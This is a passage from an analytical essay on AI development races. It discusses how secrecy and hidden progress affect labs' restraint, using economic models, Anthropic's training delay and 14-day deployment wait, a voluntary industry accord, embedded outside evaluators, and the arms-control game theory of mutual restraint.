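The model also gives a rough idea of what happens if secrecy makes being first more valuable. If a month's head start were twice as valuable, the labs would finish in under 15 months and the risk would rise to 81 percent. If it were half as valuable, they would take 29 months and the risk would fall to 49 percent.

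### Hidden progress and restraint

The labs in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it. In practice, a developer can speed up when it sees a rival doing so, and this threat may keep both slow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

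The firms always race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they keep pace with safety knowledge. At intermediate risk, either pattern is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In the stable pattern of restraint, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, while the leader at some point pauses and waits, using up its lead.

Restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible only after a lag, when the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks an informal truce can then build a lead before its rival responds. If safety knowledge advances half as fast as a firm can at full speed, a two-month lag lets a cheating firm get one month of full-speed progress ahead before its rival notices, and a six-month lag lets it get three months ahead.

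In the model, a hidden capability creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. But real AI systems can be dangerous while they are still internal, as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have warned. A firm that raced in secret would therefore immediately face some of the risk, which makes cheating less attractive than it is in the model.

The main disagreements come from these assumptions:

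| Work | What rivals see | Conclusion | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capabilities | Openness often raises the risk | Teams choose their precautions once, and the top score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capabilities | Openness lowers the risk unless small leads decide the race | Luck plays a part |
| Bostrom | Science and code | Openness makes it harder to slow down | A careful leader would spend its lead on safety |
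| Gan | Every finding, at once | Openness slows everyone | No lab can hold anything back |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Capabilities, after a lag | Secrecy makes restraint harder | Firms can answer each other's moves |

Several of these conclusions are compatible. A developer that hides its methods but reveals its capabilities keeps the slack that Bostrom values, and its rivals can still see whether it is holding back. The remaining danger, which Armstrong and colleagues identified, is that rivals who learn they are nearly level will cut corners. This danger is greatest if they have no way to agree on restraint.

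### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has recently tried slowing down while it was ahead. Amodei claims that the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve weight security and alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more capable models, some of them to alignment projects.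 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei was willing to delay training further.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so it may set the company back by far less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

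A second measure could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects such a law to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months, assuming it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these estimates are very uncertain.

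If AI's contribution to research keeps growing as it did between May and November, waiting 14 days to use each new model slows Anthropic's research by only about 3 percent, or ten days a year. The slowdown would be larger if each new model brought a bigger jump in research speed.

Outsiders have trouble checking either measure. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had finished the first stage of training some new models and would use the six weeks for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a fake pause.

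Even a genuine slowdown by one company may achieve little. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals cut the share of computing they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The rivals would also have no reason to respond unless they knew the lab had slowed down.

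The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the industry's main joint commitment, does not limit how fast companies develop AI. The US president and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and companies do not have to publish what the auditors find.

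Gan argues that the accord could make AI safer without slowing the race. In the model, raising the share of computing that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. The labs respond to the added safety by racing harder, which offsets part of the benefit. The same safety effort lowers the risk to 4 percent under a common speed rule.

### Spending a lead that rivals cannot see

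A developer can use a hidden lead to make its models safer, but it needs to know how large the lead is. Its rivals' secrecy, not its own, makes that hard to judge. Suppose the safety work takes three months, and the developer thinks its lead is equally likely to be one, four or seven months. If it does the work, it has a one-in-three chance of falling behind. A developer that dislikes those odds may skip the work even when its lead is in fact seven months.

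A developer that hides its lead also cannot use it to encourage restraint in others. Rivals that don't know the leader has paused cannot pause in response, and they may not copy its precautions. Amodei hopes that careful companies will set off a "race to the top", in which others adopt their safety practices to attract the same recruits and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. This can work only for practices that outsiders know about. He admits that the approach works best for a leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

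*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators as a solution to the problem of trust. Every frontier developer would give an outside team, such as one from METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to the plan without waiting for other developers and has begun working with such evaluators.

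Evaluators could report quite a lot without describing methods:

| What they might report | What rivals could check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| The share of computing used to make models more capable | Whether the developer has slowed down | Something about its priorities |
| When a model finished training and when researchers began using it | Whether the developer waited 14 days | How often it trains a new model |
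| A rough score for its best internal model | How far ahead it is | That better performance is possible |

The score is the most sensitive of these, because a rival can learn from it that some line of research has succeeded. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, has a similar problem. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops some of its research, and the other developers learn of the failure and stop related research too. The warning might prevent an accident, but rivals also learn from it what AI can now do.

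Evaluators have to see more than they report, so they could also take secrets to a rival. Based on the earlier figures for staff turnover, a secret known to 30 employees lasts a median of 14 months before one of them joins a close rival. Adding ten evaluators who know the secret and are as likely as the employees to join a rival would reduce this to about 10 months. A long ban on working for competitors would help, and many checks do not require evaluators to know how a method works.

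Arms-control negotiators face the same problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they threaten a country's security. Anthropic faced this problem when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

Katzke and Futerman are nevertheless hopeful about an agreement between states not to build superintelligence. They think a project to build it would be hard to hide, since it would need enormous data centers, and that each side would prefer mutual restraint to winning a dangerous race. If so, inspections need not be perfect. Suppose each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and nothing if it holds back alone. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely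 to do the same.

That figure depends on how much a side gains by racing alone. If racing alone is worth 8, each side has to be more than 33 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. If racing alone is worth 12, which is more than mutual restraint is worth, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even perfect information about the other's plans will not stop it from racing. Secrecy about methods can push developers toward the second case if it lets the winner keep its lead for longer.
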